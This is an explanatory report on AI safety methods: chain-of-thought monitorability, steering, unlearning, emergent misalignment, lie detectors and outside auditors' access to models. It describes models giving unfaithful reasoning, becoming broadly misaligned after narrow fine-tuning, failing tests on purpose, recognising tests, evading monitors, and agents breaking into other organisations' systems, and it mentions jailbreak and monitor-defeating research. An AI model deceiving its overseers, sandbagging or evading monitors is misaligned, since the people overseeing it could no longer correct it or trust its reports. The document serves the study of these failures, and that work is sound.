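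The method depends on the text reflecting the reasoning, and researchers can test this to some extent from outside. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues gave 15 frontier models 4,834 pairs of yes-or-no questions, such as whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X. Exactly one answer in each pair should be yes. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It reasoned about hemispheres and said no. When they reversed the question, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and again said no.

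The study sampled ten replies to each question. It counted a pair as unfaithful only if accuracy on its two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and the errors followed the model's general lean towards yes or no on questions of that type. GPT-4o-mini was unfaithful on about 13% of pairs, DeepSeek R1 on 0.37%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a short thinking budget on two pairs, or 0.04%. These models are now old, but we can't assume newer ones are better, because some of the newer models did worse than their predecessors.

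Arcuschin and colleagues call this *behavioural* faithfulness and say it is necessary but not sufficient for the text to match the model's internal reasoning. A model could answer every pair consistently and still write reasoning that had little to do with how it reached the answers. Inconsistency might also have an innocent explanation, since rewording a question can change which facts a model recalls. To help decide between these explanations, the researchers trained probes and found that the lean towards yes or no was partly present in the activations before the reasoning began.

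A monitor can also misread a faithful chain of thought. Li and colleagues had a jury of three OpenAI models grade other models' analyses of possible security flaws in code. The jury saw the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. On analyses by a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, it chose the right one of three grades 42% of the time, while always choosing "correct" would have scored 53%. Across three graded models, people had marked 34 analyses incorrect, and the jury rejected only 4 of them. In one case it unanimously accepted a claim that stray null characters would overflow a buffer, although the functions involved all stop at the same null character. Two human experts given the same material agreed with each other moderately well, so the task was possible.

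They found the opposite combination when they gave models factual questions with a hint attributed to an authority. On a small set of cases, a monitor separated the answers that the hint had changed from those it hadn't, but seven analyses of the models' internals did not let them isolate a compact mechanism behind the change. The monitor's success is less impressive than it sounds, since a rule that used only the final answer did equally well. Still, the results suggest that developers should test monitoring directly rather than infer from faithfulness tests that it works.

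Developers have started to do so. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, a 2025 paper, proposes cheap measures of two ingredients, legibility (whether a reader can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether the text contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer). OpenAI uses a larger suite of tests, by Guan and colleagues, in which a monitor answers questions about what a model did. In some of them, testers slip a hint into the task and ask the monitor whether it influenced the answer. The score, called g-mean², combines two rates:

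g-mean² = (share of true cases the monitor flags) × (share of false cases it clears)

A monitor that flags 80% of true cases and clears 90% of false ones scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies the same public tests to another developer's model, so results may become easier to compare across companies.

In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that the company's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, was less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Much of the concern came from adversarial tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. But OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also shows a decline under ordinary conditions. Monitors that read only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on Sol at most chain lengths, though the gap narrowed as chains got longer.

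OpenAI attributes most of the decline to Astra's shorter chains, which often omit or weaken the evidence a monitor needs and are sometimes empty. It also suspects that Astra is less inclined to verbalise its reasoning and has less need to, which would weaken both of the reasons Korbak and colleagues gave for expecting the method to work. Length doesn't explain the whole decline, since in tests on health queries and destructive actions, Astra remained harder to monitor even when its chains were as long as Sol's. Testers could see that their intervention had shifted Astra's answers overall, but the reason stated in the chain seemed unrelated to the intervention.

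Monitors that saw only Astra's actions and final answers did better than they had with Sol. Some of this improvement was real, since Astra's answers mentioned the hint more often, and some came from monitors misjudging Sol. Monitors that saw everything generally did worse with Astra than with Sol. OpenAI also reports that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol, so a less monitorable model isn't necessarily a worse-behaved one. OpenAI concludes that developers need auditing techniques "beyond examining the model's chain of thought".

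Changes in architecture could weaken the method further. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, which run activations through the same layers repeatedly before writing a token. This allows more reasoning to happen without text. Several safety experts told Fortune they were less worried about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until models' reasoning became completely opaque.

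*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports more hopeful results. Further training substantially restored monitorability in models where researchers had deliberately degraded it, and improved it in models they hadn't degraded. Korbak and colleagues had warned, however, that training directly on the chain of thought could make it less faithful. The model might reason more openly, or it might just learn to write reasoning that monitors recognise. In the 2026 paper, training also improved predictions by activation probes, which is some evidence that it changed more than the wording.

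Chain-of-thought monitoring aims to catch bad behaviour and needs only black-box access to the raw text of a model's reasoning. The transcript is enough evidence when a model writes that it is going to cheat and then cheats. But a developer who sees no sign of bad intent in a chain of thought and concludes that the model had none is assuming that the text reflects the model's computation, which transcripts alone can't establish.

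### Activation steering

Steering adds a multiple of a chosen direction *v* to the activations at some layer, for every token:

*h*′ = *h* + α*v*

Here *h* is the original activation vector and α sets the strength of the steering. Steering requires access to activations, but researchers often judge the result by reading what the steered model writes, as they would judge a new prompt.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) steered GPT-4o along an internal direction associated with toxic characters. A separate grader model scored the answers to 44 prompts for malicious or unethical content. Since steering strongly enough in almost any direction turns a model's writing to nonsense, they limited the strength so that no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. Anyone with the transcripts could have checked that the steered model gave worse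 answers, but the finding that this particular direction helps to produce them depends on knowing what the researchers changed inside the model.

Intervening on other directions for comparison also helps test a conclusion about the direction. Li and colleagues trained a probe for whether a model's reasoning identifies a security flaw, then removed the information along the probe's direction by replacing it with its average value. This changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, while doing the same to five random directions changed between 5 and 11. The difference was borderline (*p* = 0.051). The intervention also removed the identification of the flaw from the text in 13 of 27 cases, which was somewhat stronger evidence (*p* = 0.034). A reader with only the transcripts might well have attributed all 15 changed verdicts to the probe's direction.

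The 2025 Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety lists steering under both black-box and white-box safety. The black-box page gives the same reasons for expecting steering to help as those given for iterative alignment, which may explain why the reviewers put the two near each other. The page defines steering as working "without touching weights", but the first paper it lists is *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*.

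Steering could reasonably go under either heading. Like training on human preferences, it changes a model's internals and is often judged by the model's outputs. It usually differs from that training because developers choose the steering direction using a measurement inside the model. A developer who instead tried random directions and kept whichever gave the politest answers would have white-box access but would not be using any evidence from the model's internals.

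### Unlearning

Unlearning means removing particular knowledge or abilities from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. For example, a developer might want to remove a model's knowledge of dangerous virology but keep the rest of its knowledge of biology. Arb Research calls the agenda "a mixture of black-box and white-box approaches" but lists it as black-box.

A simple method that works on outputs is called gradient ascent. The developer collects texts on the unwanted subject and runs ordinary training backwards on them:

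new weight = old weight + step size × gradient

The plus sign makes the model worse at predicting these texts. Since there is no limit to how bad a prediction can get, the model will eventually lose the ability to write at all. Developers therefore mix in normal training on texts they want it to keep predicting well. A gentler version trains the model to give a harmless answer, such as "I don't know", to questions on the subject.

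Representation misdirection, by contrast, sets a target for the activations. The developer chooses a layer and a fixed random vector *u*, and trains the model to make this loss small:

loss = ‖*h*(unwanted text) − *cu*‖² + λ‖*h*(other text) − *h*₀(other text)‖²

The first term pushes the activations for unwanted text towards a meaningless vector, and *c* sets the size of that vector. The second term keeps the activations for other text close to the original model's activations, *h*₀, and λ sets the weight of this term. The later layers then receive little useful information when the unwanted subject comes up.

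Gradient ascent and representation misdirection both compute gradients and change weights, so in their usual form both need white-box access. A customer of a fine-tuning service could still train a model to say "I don't know", but couldn't set a target for a vector that the service never exposes. Gradient ascent uses only the model's predictions, while representation misdirection uses its activations.

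The difference mostly disappears when developers check the result. They typically ask the model questions on the unwanted subject, which it should now fail, and on other subjects, where it should do as well as before. These tests are enough if the aim is to stop the model from giving out the information, but not if the aim is to remove the knowledge, because a model can fail a test on something it still has stored. Developers can also fine-tune the model briefly on a little related material. If it recovers answers that the material didn't contain, much of the knowledge was probably still there. This check requires changing the model's weights, but researchers judge the outcome from its answers.

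### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow task produces bad behaviour in many other contexts, is hard to classify as black-box or white-box because it is a finding rather than a method. Researchers discovered it by observing models' behaviour, then examined the models' internals to look for the cause.

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, describe the original experiment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks, each answered only with code that had an undisclosed security flaw. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar tasks. It also sometimes answered harmless questions unrelated to code by giving malicious advice or saying that AI should enslave humans. On a chosen set of questions, 20% of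 its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%.

Betley and colleagues trained other models to rule out the possibility that any fine-tuning on code, or any training that weakens a model's safeguards, would cause broad misalignment. Models trained on secure code didn't become broadly misaligned, and neither did models trained to comply with harmful requests. The most telling comparison used the same insecure code, but with users who had asked for it, for instance to teach a class. Those models didn't become broadly misaligned either. The researchers infer that the effect depends on the intent the training examples seem to show, not just on their content.

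They could draw this conclusion about the cause without examining the model's internals because they controlled the training data. They also found the effect after training on sequences with many numbers that have bad associations, such as 666, though mainly when the test questions were formatted like the training examples. An open-weight Qwen model let them track the probability of misaligned answers during training. This probability began to diverge from that of models trained on secure code after about 40 steps, while the model kept improving at the narrow task, so stopping training early was not an easy fix.

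Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the internal cause of the misalignment. They trained a sparse autoencoder with about 2.1 million features on activations from GPT-4o's middle layer. They then ran the model on the same prompts before and after fine-tuning it on bad advice, ranked the features by how much their activity had increased, and steered the model with each of the top 1,000. Ten of these features had especially strong effects on misalignment.

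The most effective feature, which Wang and colleagues named the "toxic persona", responded to speech by morally questionable characters. Pushing the original GPT-4o towards it produced misaligned answers, and pushing the misaligned models away from it suppressed such answers. Several other features related to sarcasm. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to imitate many characters, including nasty ones, from its original training text. Fine-tuning on bad advice would then strengthen a character who gives such advice, along with the rest of that character's behaviour.

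The toxic persona feature also gave an earlier warning than the behavioural test. In mixtures of good and bad training data, its activity rose substantially when only 5% of the examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still 0%. Misaligned answers appeared when 25% of the examples were bad for health advice, and 75% for code. This is a good result for white-box methods, but the researchers acknowledge that it was a fairly easy case. They already knew what misbehaviour to look for, could reproduce it readily, and had chosen the feature with the help of the same behavioural test. When they ranked features using only the training data, the persona features were still among the top 100, so someone who didn't know about the problem might have spotted them, but would still have needed a way to tell which of the 100 mattered.

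Some of the explanation was also visible without looking inside the model. Wang and colleagues trained OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini to give incorrect answers, then read its chains of thought and found that it sometimes described itself as having a "bad boy persona". A black-box researcher could have formed the persona hypothesis from these chains of thought alone, but could not have found the feature that controls the persona.

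Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found similar features in four open-weight models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026). Steering with a single feature could make up to 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned, and could return misaligned models to nearly their original misalignment rates. The researchers traced the features to web documents of the kind used in training and found recurring stories about villains and domination. The explanation seems to hold beyond GPT-4o.

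### Two kinds of lie detector

Arb Research describes lie detection as building "white- or black-box detectors", and lists all of it as white-box. The detectors can be surprisingly alike.

Suppose a model tells a buyer that a used car has never been in an accident. A black-box detector responds with a fixed list of yes-or-no questions, many of which have nothing to do with cars. It records the answers as a list of ones and zeros, *a*, and computes

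probability of a lie = σ(*w* · *a* + *b*)

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The weights *w* and the constant *b* come from training on conversations in which researchers had instructed a model to lie or to tell the truth. The method relies on models answering later questions a little differently after a lie. Nobody has to know why, and the individual questions needn't make sense as questions about honesty.

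A white-box detector skips the questions. It takes the activations *h* from the model's statement about the car, often averaged over the tokens, and computes

probability of a lie = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

This is the same kind of classifier, and researchers can train it on the same conversations. Only the list of numbers is different. If the questioner records the probability of "yes" instead of the answer, the access becomes grey-box and the two detectors are even more similar.

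A method that asks follow-up questions works on any model with a chat window, but every check takes extra queries, and a model might learn to answer the follow-ups as an honest one would. A probe adds almost no computation and doesn't depend on further answers from the model, but its user needs access to the activations and has to train a new probe for each model.

Both kinds of detector also share a weakness: they learn from examples of lying, and the easiest way to get these is to tell a model to lie. A detector trained this way may have learned to recognise obedience to an instruction, or play-acting, and a model that deceives someone for its own reasons need not be doing either. Researchers also disagree about what they want to detect. According to Arb Research, some definitions require an intent to deceive, while others require only that the model states something it believes to be false.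 Researchers still have to choose a definition when they can look inside the model.

### Models that describe activations

A language model's activations are lists of several thousand numbers, which most people can't easily interpret. Some researchers therefore train a second language model to take these activations as input and answer questions about them in plain English. Such models are sometimes called activation oracles.

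To make training examples, a researcher needs activations for which she already knows the right answer. She might instruct a target model to talk like a pirate, run it on an ordinary question and save its activations at some layer. She then gives the reader model a prompt that contains a few placeholder tokens and asks how the target is about to speak, and she replaces the placeholders' activations with the saved ones. The prompt doesn't include the pirate instruction, so the reader has to get the correct answer, "like a pirate", from the activations. Training adjusts the reader's weights until it answers well on many thousands of such examples, covering many different questions. Researchers hope it will learn to interpret activations in general, including for questions it wasn't trained on.

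Arb Research's 2025 review lists a related agenda, in which a model learns to explain itself. Researchers first apply a white-box method, for example to find out which part of a prompt affected an answer, and then train the model to predict the result. After training, anyone can ask the model the question in a chat window. This needs only black-box access, but the answer's value comes from the internal measurements used in training and from whatever access the model has to its own workings. Rather than using either main heading, the review places this agenda under "make AI solve it", near debate, in which models argue opposing sides so that people can judge between them.

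A reader is itself a language model, so it can give a fluent but false answer by guessing from the wording of the question or filling in what usually goes with what it has detected. To check its answers, researchers can build a model organism with a secret, such as a hidden goal, and see whether the reader reports it. They can also swap in activations from an unrelated prompt, which should change the answer, or steer the target along a direction that corresponds to the answer. Even a correct description may refer to information that the target carries but never uses, a limitation that probes share.

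A more demanding check treats the explanation as a prediction. If a model chose an answer because of a certain detail in the prompt, changing that detail should change the answer. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) uses such counterfactual experiments to evaluate explanations of models' behaviour. In its tests on the small open-weight model Qwen3-8B, interpretability tools gave no improvement over explanations based only on the transcript, whether or not the model reasoned in writing first. The experiments also exposed chains of thought that omitted important parts of a decision. The same behavioural test can be used on explanations based on activations, a transcript or the model's own reasoning.

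| Agenda | Access | Evidence | Aim | Why it resists sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | Black-box, if the raw text is available | Behavioural, often read as evidence of internal reasoning | Behaviour | A clean chain is reassuring only if the text reflects the computation |
| Activation steering | Grey-box or white-box | Behavioural for the effect, internal for the role of the direction | Behaviour or mechanism | Researchers change activations and judge the answers |
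| Unlearning | White-box; grey-box for some training on answers | Predictions or activations during training, mostly answers afterwards | Behaviour, or removal of the stored knowledge | Failing a test doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone |
| Emergent misalignment | Grey-box to discover, white-box to explain | Behavioural, then internal | Behaviour, then mechanism | It is a phenomenon that researchers study with both kinds of method |
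| Lie detectors | Black-box for follow-up questions, grey-box or white-box for probes | Behavioural or internal | Behaviour | Nearly the same classifier can use answers or activations |
| Models that describe activations | Grey-box or white-box to read activations; black-box to question a self-explaining model after training | Internal, reported in words and often checked by behaviour | Mechanism, or an explanation of behaviour | An internal measurement reaches the user as ordinary text |

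## Who is given access to a model's internals

The companies that train closed models decide who may look inside them, and for years they let hardly anyone do so. According to Casper and colleagues, every publicly known outside audit of a leading closed model up to January 2024 relied on black-box access, sometimes with a little documentation. In 2023 the group now called METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, examined GPT-4 before its release. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* reports that the group didn't have the final version of the model and couldn't do its own fine-tuning.

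### Four kinds of access

Casper and colleagues sort access into four kinds. The first three are black-box, grey-box and white-box access, and each includes the access before it. The fourth, "outside-the-box" access, means information about how the developer built and uses the model, such as training data, source code, documentation and the results of internal tests. It is separate from the other three, since a developer could hand over every document about a model and never let the auditor run it.

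A black-box auditor can run test questions and try attacks. A grey-box auditor can also see output probabilities, which help her search for attacks more effectively. For example, she might see that a change to the prompt raised the chance of a harmful reply from 0.1% to 2%, even if every reply she sampled was a refusal. White-box access also lets her use gradients in that search and study the model with interpretability tools. Outside-the-box access lets her trace a fault to the data or decisions that caused it, and aim her tests at whatever the developer's tests missed.

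Researchers differ on where grey-box access ends and white-box access begins. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count fine-tuning on an auditor's own data as grey-box access. Casper and colleagues class all fine-tuning as more than grey-box access, although Casper is an author of both papers.

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model is hiding an ability to break into computer networks. With black-box access, she gives it a hundred practice break-ins, and it completes four. It may be unable to do the rest, refusing to, or failing on purpose. She can ask for a version without refusal training, which Charnock and colleagues still count as black-box access, and for the raw chain of thought, which might show the model deciding to fail. If the score stays at four and the reasoning shows no sign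 of deliberate failure, she can only try more prompts.

Grey-box access gives the researcher the output probabilities, so she switches to four-option multiple-choice questions on network security. The model nearly always picks a wrong answer, but the right answer is nearly always a close second. A model that knew nothing would rank the right answer second only about a quarter of the time, so this one evidently knows much of the material. If the developer lets her fine-tune the model, she can train it on a few dozen solved break-ins. A jump from four to sixty would suggest that the model already had the ability, because so few examples could hardly have taught it from scratch.

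With white-box access, she can train a probe on activations from runs in which she told the model to fail deliberately, then use it during the practice break-ins. Like the lie detectors, the probe may have learned to detect obedience rather than deliberate failure. She can also use gradients to search for a change to the activations, rather than to the prompt, that makes the model succeed. Casper and colleagues call this a latent space attack. A thorough search that finds no such change is better evidence that the model lacks the ability than a long list of failed prompts. A successful search is harder to interpret, because there may be no prompt that produces those activations.

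Outside-the-box access, which includes the training data and the developer's records, might answer the question faster than any of this. The training data may contain thousands of worked examples of break-ins. The records may show that an earlier version completed fifty of the hundred tasks before safety training, which would mean the training probably suppressed the ability without removing it. She cannot prove at any level of access that the ability is absent, but with more access she can rule out more of the ways it might be hidden.

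### The argument against black-box audits

Casper and colleagues begin their case by noting that a language model accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so auditors have to guess which ones matter. Auditors often miss jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards, and backdoors, which are behaviours that a secret trigger sets off. A developer who knows the test questions can also train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault.

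An auditor who sees only a chatbot's replies can't tell which part of the product produced them. If the chatbot doesn't explain how to make a bomb, the model may have declined, or a separate filter may have blocked its answer. The difference matters if someone later steals the weights, because the thief can run the model without the filter. Asking the model why it did something doesn't help much, since its explanations tend not to match its reasoning. When the auditor does find a fault, the developer can do little with a list of bad replies except train the model against them, which may not fix the cause.

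"Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" argues that white-box tools work better than black-box ones. Many black-box attacks are slow versions of white-box ones. Some, for example, use thousands of queries to estimate a gradient that an auditor with access to the model's internals could compute directly. Attackers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by running a gradient search on an open-weight model, then trying the results on the closed models. White-box searches also find strings of apparent gibberish that trigger harmful replies and that a person writing prompts would be very unlikely to think of.

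Casper and colleagues' most ambitious claim is that white-box access could help show that a fault is absent. A finite number of prompts can reveal a fault but can't rule one out without further assumptions, whereas someone who understood the computation could in principle predict the model's behaviour for whole classes of input. Their example is less convincing than the principle. Suppose an auditor worries that a model panders to its users' politics. If no classifier could tell from the activations whether a user had claimed to be liberal or conservative, that would be good evidence that the model treats the two alike. But almost any competent chatbot would fail this test, whether or not it panders, because it has to carry that information in its activations to answer "which side did I say I was on?" Casper and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can yet give a detailed mechanistic account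 of a leading model, so this part of their argument is mostly about what white-box access might make possible later.

"Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits" argues that a weak audit can do harm if people trust a system because it was audited. It also warns that early habits tend to harden into rules, so black-box audits could become the legal standard merely because they came first. The paper concludes that auditors should disclose what access they had, and that they should get more access where people want more scrutiny.

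Cen and Alur, by contrast, argue that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit and that it also has advantages. The same test works on any model, whatever its internals, there is less risk of a leak, and the results reflect how the system would behave in practice. That last advantage shrinks if a model can distinguish a test from ordinary use. Still, the two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Cen and Alur leave open when an auditor needs stronger access, and Casper and colleagues would say it is needed whenever a wrong verdict would have serious consequences.

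### Theft, trade secrets, cost and skill

Developers worry most about theft of the weights. Casper and colleagues propose a technical solution they call de facto white-box access, in which auditors run white-box tools through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. An auditor could write tests on a mock model she fully controls, then send them to the developer to run on the real one. The interface would need careful design because it isn't obvious which numbers are safe to share. A small subset of the weights probably reveals little, but the products of weights and activations may be enough to reconstruct the parameters. Charnock and colleagues note that even output probabilities can expose a model's size and architecture.

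Developers can give auditors access to a model without sending them the weights by having them work on site. There is precedent for inspecting a dangerous and secret technology this way. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs more than 300 inspectors, from about 80 countries, to visit nuclear facilities. On-site access protects the weights better than it protects trade secrets, because auditors remember what they learn, and those who work for several developers may unintentionally pass it on.

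Legal safeguards have to address the risk that auditors will leak trade secrets. Financial auditors already work under confidentiality clauses, agreed terms of engagement and, in the United States, statutory rules on conflicts of interest. Casper and colleagues also point out that AI companies constantly recruit one another's researchers, who may well carry more secrets to competitors than auditors would.

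Proposals for outside access deal less fully with the burden on developers. Somebody has to build the interface, supervise the auditors and answer their questions, and the people who could do this are often busy. Charnock and colleagues suggest shared standards to shorten negotiations and a single member of staff to handle the auditors. These would help, but a month of outside testing could still delay a release.

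The objection about auditors' skill is the strongest, and Casper and colleagues largely concede it. White-box tools lag behind the leading models, and most people who know how to get the best performance from a model work for its developer. After METR audited an Anthropic model, Anthropic said it could have helped METR find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about METR's approach. Casper and colleagues propose that developers give technical help when auditors ask for it, though this also gives developers some influence over their own audits. An auditing game directly tested how much capable teams gain from extra access by giving some teams more access than others.

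### What the rules require

In the European Union, the regulator has the strongest claim to see inside a model. Article 92 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model to investigate risks to the Union as a whole, or to check whether the developer is complying with the Act when the information already gathered is insufficient. The Commission may request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and a developer that refuses faces a fine.

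That wording doesn't mention weights or activations. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (July 2026) is more specific. The access the Commission requests may include the weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the means "to inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model", which seems to cover activation steering. It may extend to everything the developer's own employees can do. The Commission may also require the developer to switch off logging that would record what the evaluators did. According to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) from artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Commission's enforcement powers, including access to models, begin on 2 August 2026. On paper, European law therefore allows all the access Casper and colleagues could want, but only for the Commission and the independent experts it appoints.

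Other evaluators depend on the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). A developer can follow the code to show that it complies with the Act, or show this in some other way. The safety chapter, the European Commission explains, is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises what it asks of them. They must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models, unless a model is already proven comparably safe or they can't find an evaluator after reasonable efforts. They must also give these evaluators adequate access, for example to "model activations, gradients, logits, chains-of-thought" and the version with the fewest safety measures. (Logits are the raw scores from which a model computes its output probabilities.)

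The code's standard is "appropriate" access, and its examples, which sound like white-box access, only illustrate what might be adequate. Charnock and colleagues think that black-box access with basic documentation could be the minimum that meets the standard. They treat grey-box access as the state of the art and white-box access as a further step that companies may take, but acknowledge that others could read the code differently. The code is clearer about how long evaluators should get, which is at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

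American rules are less specific about access. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to describe publicly how they use outside evaluators, but doesn't entitle those evaluators to any particular access. In September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that the accord encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" and that the level of access remains an open question.

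### What outside evaluators have received

In 2025, evaluators usually got much less access than the code describes. Charnock and colleagues found from Anthropic's system cards (the safety reports that accompany its models) that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. In that time, an evaluator can run existing tests but can seldom design new ones or repeat those that fail. Some evaluators could read raw chains of thought, and OpenAI and Anthropic gave the British and American government institutes several versions of their safety filters, with details of the design. But as of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box methods on a closed model.

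Outside reviewers could get documents more easily than activations. In 2025 Anthropic gave METR unredacted internal material, written answers and interviews with key employees so that METR could review the company's report on the risks from its models. METR was critiquing Anthropic's argument, which is a more limited job than building a case from scratch, and it depended on Anthropic for the evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), on a later Anthropic report, notes that the report relied substantially on internal tests and a staff survey that weren't public. METR had seen some of this evidence through other work with the company, but did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

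Developers came under more pressure in the summer of 2026, after AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' systems. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, pledged to bring outside evaluators into the company with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same.

Anthropic was the first developer to give outside evaluators employee-level access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that in October it gave six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. METR can publish findings about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without Anthropic's approval. Anthropic can insist on narrow redactions, but METR can publicly dispute them without revealing what they cover. According to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level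 access*, Anthropic compared the arrangement to the inspectors whom regulators station permanently inside large banks. The comparison somewhat overstates METR's independence, because a bank, unlike Anthropic, doesn't choose who inspects it.

METR is the only evaluator at the highest of Anthropic's three planned levels. Anthropic's first named partner was Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays for Faculty's work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

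In November, OpenAI named four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table lists their tasks and access, along with two of Anthropic's arrangements.

| Evaluator | Task | Access |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Roughly that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams, without customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
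| SecureBio, at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a risk report | Limited to a narrow investigation; Anthropic must approve publication |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Selected models and training checkpoints (saved versions from during training), relevant training data, monitoring systems, some researchers |
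| METR, at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples from checkpoints, records of training and tests, monitoring records |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, the tests and their results, some researchers |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Model internals |

Most of this is outside-the-box access. The evaluators can learn far more than before about how the companies train, test and watch their models, but only Goodfire, an interpretability company, has a task that explicitly involves analysing internals. Goodfire will publish some of its findings, but they are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that this looks a lot like contract work.

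The evaluators' access also falls well short of an employee's. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that none of the evaluators can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. As thezvi notes, none of the four tasks is to check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments.

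Employees may also hesitate to talk. CNBC reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, who had led the 2025 paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this.

Even narrow access can be productive. That same month, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had spent three weeks trying to defeat the system OpenAI uses to catch misbehaviour by its own agents. They found several new vulnerabilities.

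### White-box research from outside

At most a few dozen people work as embedded evaluators. A university researcher who wants to study activations has to use an open-weight model, which she can download and change. Wang and colleagues could look for the toxic persona inside GPT-4o because they worked at OpenAI. Nobody outside the company can repeat that work on the same model, so Vetter and colleagues used open-weight models instead.

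The research institute Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed models in 2026, so outsiders can study fairly advanced models. But the estimate compares capabilities, and two models with similar scores may work quite differently inside. If GPT-6 Astra uses looped transformers, as Fortune reported, tools built for ordinary transformers may need adapting, and outsiders can't test them on Astra without OpenAI's permission. Many researchers also lack the hardware to run the largest open-weight models, so they study small ones instead. Casper and colleagues mention the National Deep Inference Facility, an American project, as one way to provide more resources.

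They also argue that no benchmark for an auditing tool is as informative as using the tool on a real system. Developers can reasonably say that white-box tools haven't been shown to be useful on leading models, but the researchers who build many of those tools can't test them on those models without the developers' permission.

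## The argument that behaviour alone cannot show a model is safe

Developers would have little reason to open their models to anyone if behaviour alone could show that a model is safe. The main argument for white-box research is that it can't, and it goes like this:

1. To call a model safe is to make a claim about situations in which nobody has tested it.
2. A capable model may recognise a test and behave differently in it.
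3. Good behaviour in tests therefore fits both a safe model and an unsafe one.
4. Safe and unsafe models differ internally, in ways that people can read.

If all four premises hold, anyone who wants to show that a model is safe has to look inside it.

Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, made most of this argument in *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023). He favours "understanding-based" evaluations, in which developers have to show that they understand what kind of model they have trained, not just that it passed some tests. Amodei made a similar argument to a wider audience in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He compares testing a model for deceit by talking to it with asking a man whether he is a terrorist. You might learn something from the answer, but you wouldn't rely on it. Amodei wants something like an MRI scan for AI, and Anthropic aims for interpretability to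 detect most model problems reliably by 2027.

If the first three premises are true and the fourth is false, looking inside a model doesn't help, and nobody can show that a capable model is safe. Some critics of interpretability believe something close to this.

### Situations nobody has tested

Suppose a model does something dangerous in one conversation in a million. A developer who runs 10,000 test conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing it. If the model has 100 million conversations a day with the public, the dangerous behaviour will occur about 100 times a day. These numbers are invented, but tests always cover a tiny share of what users will type, so the first premise is hard to dispute.

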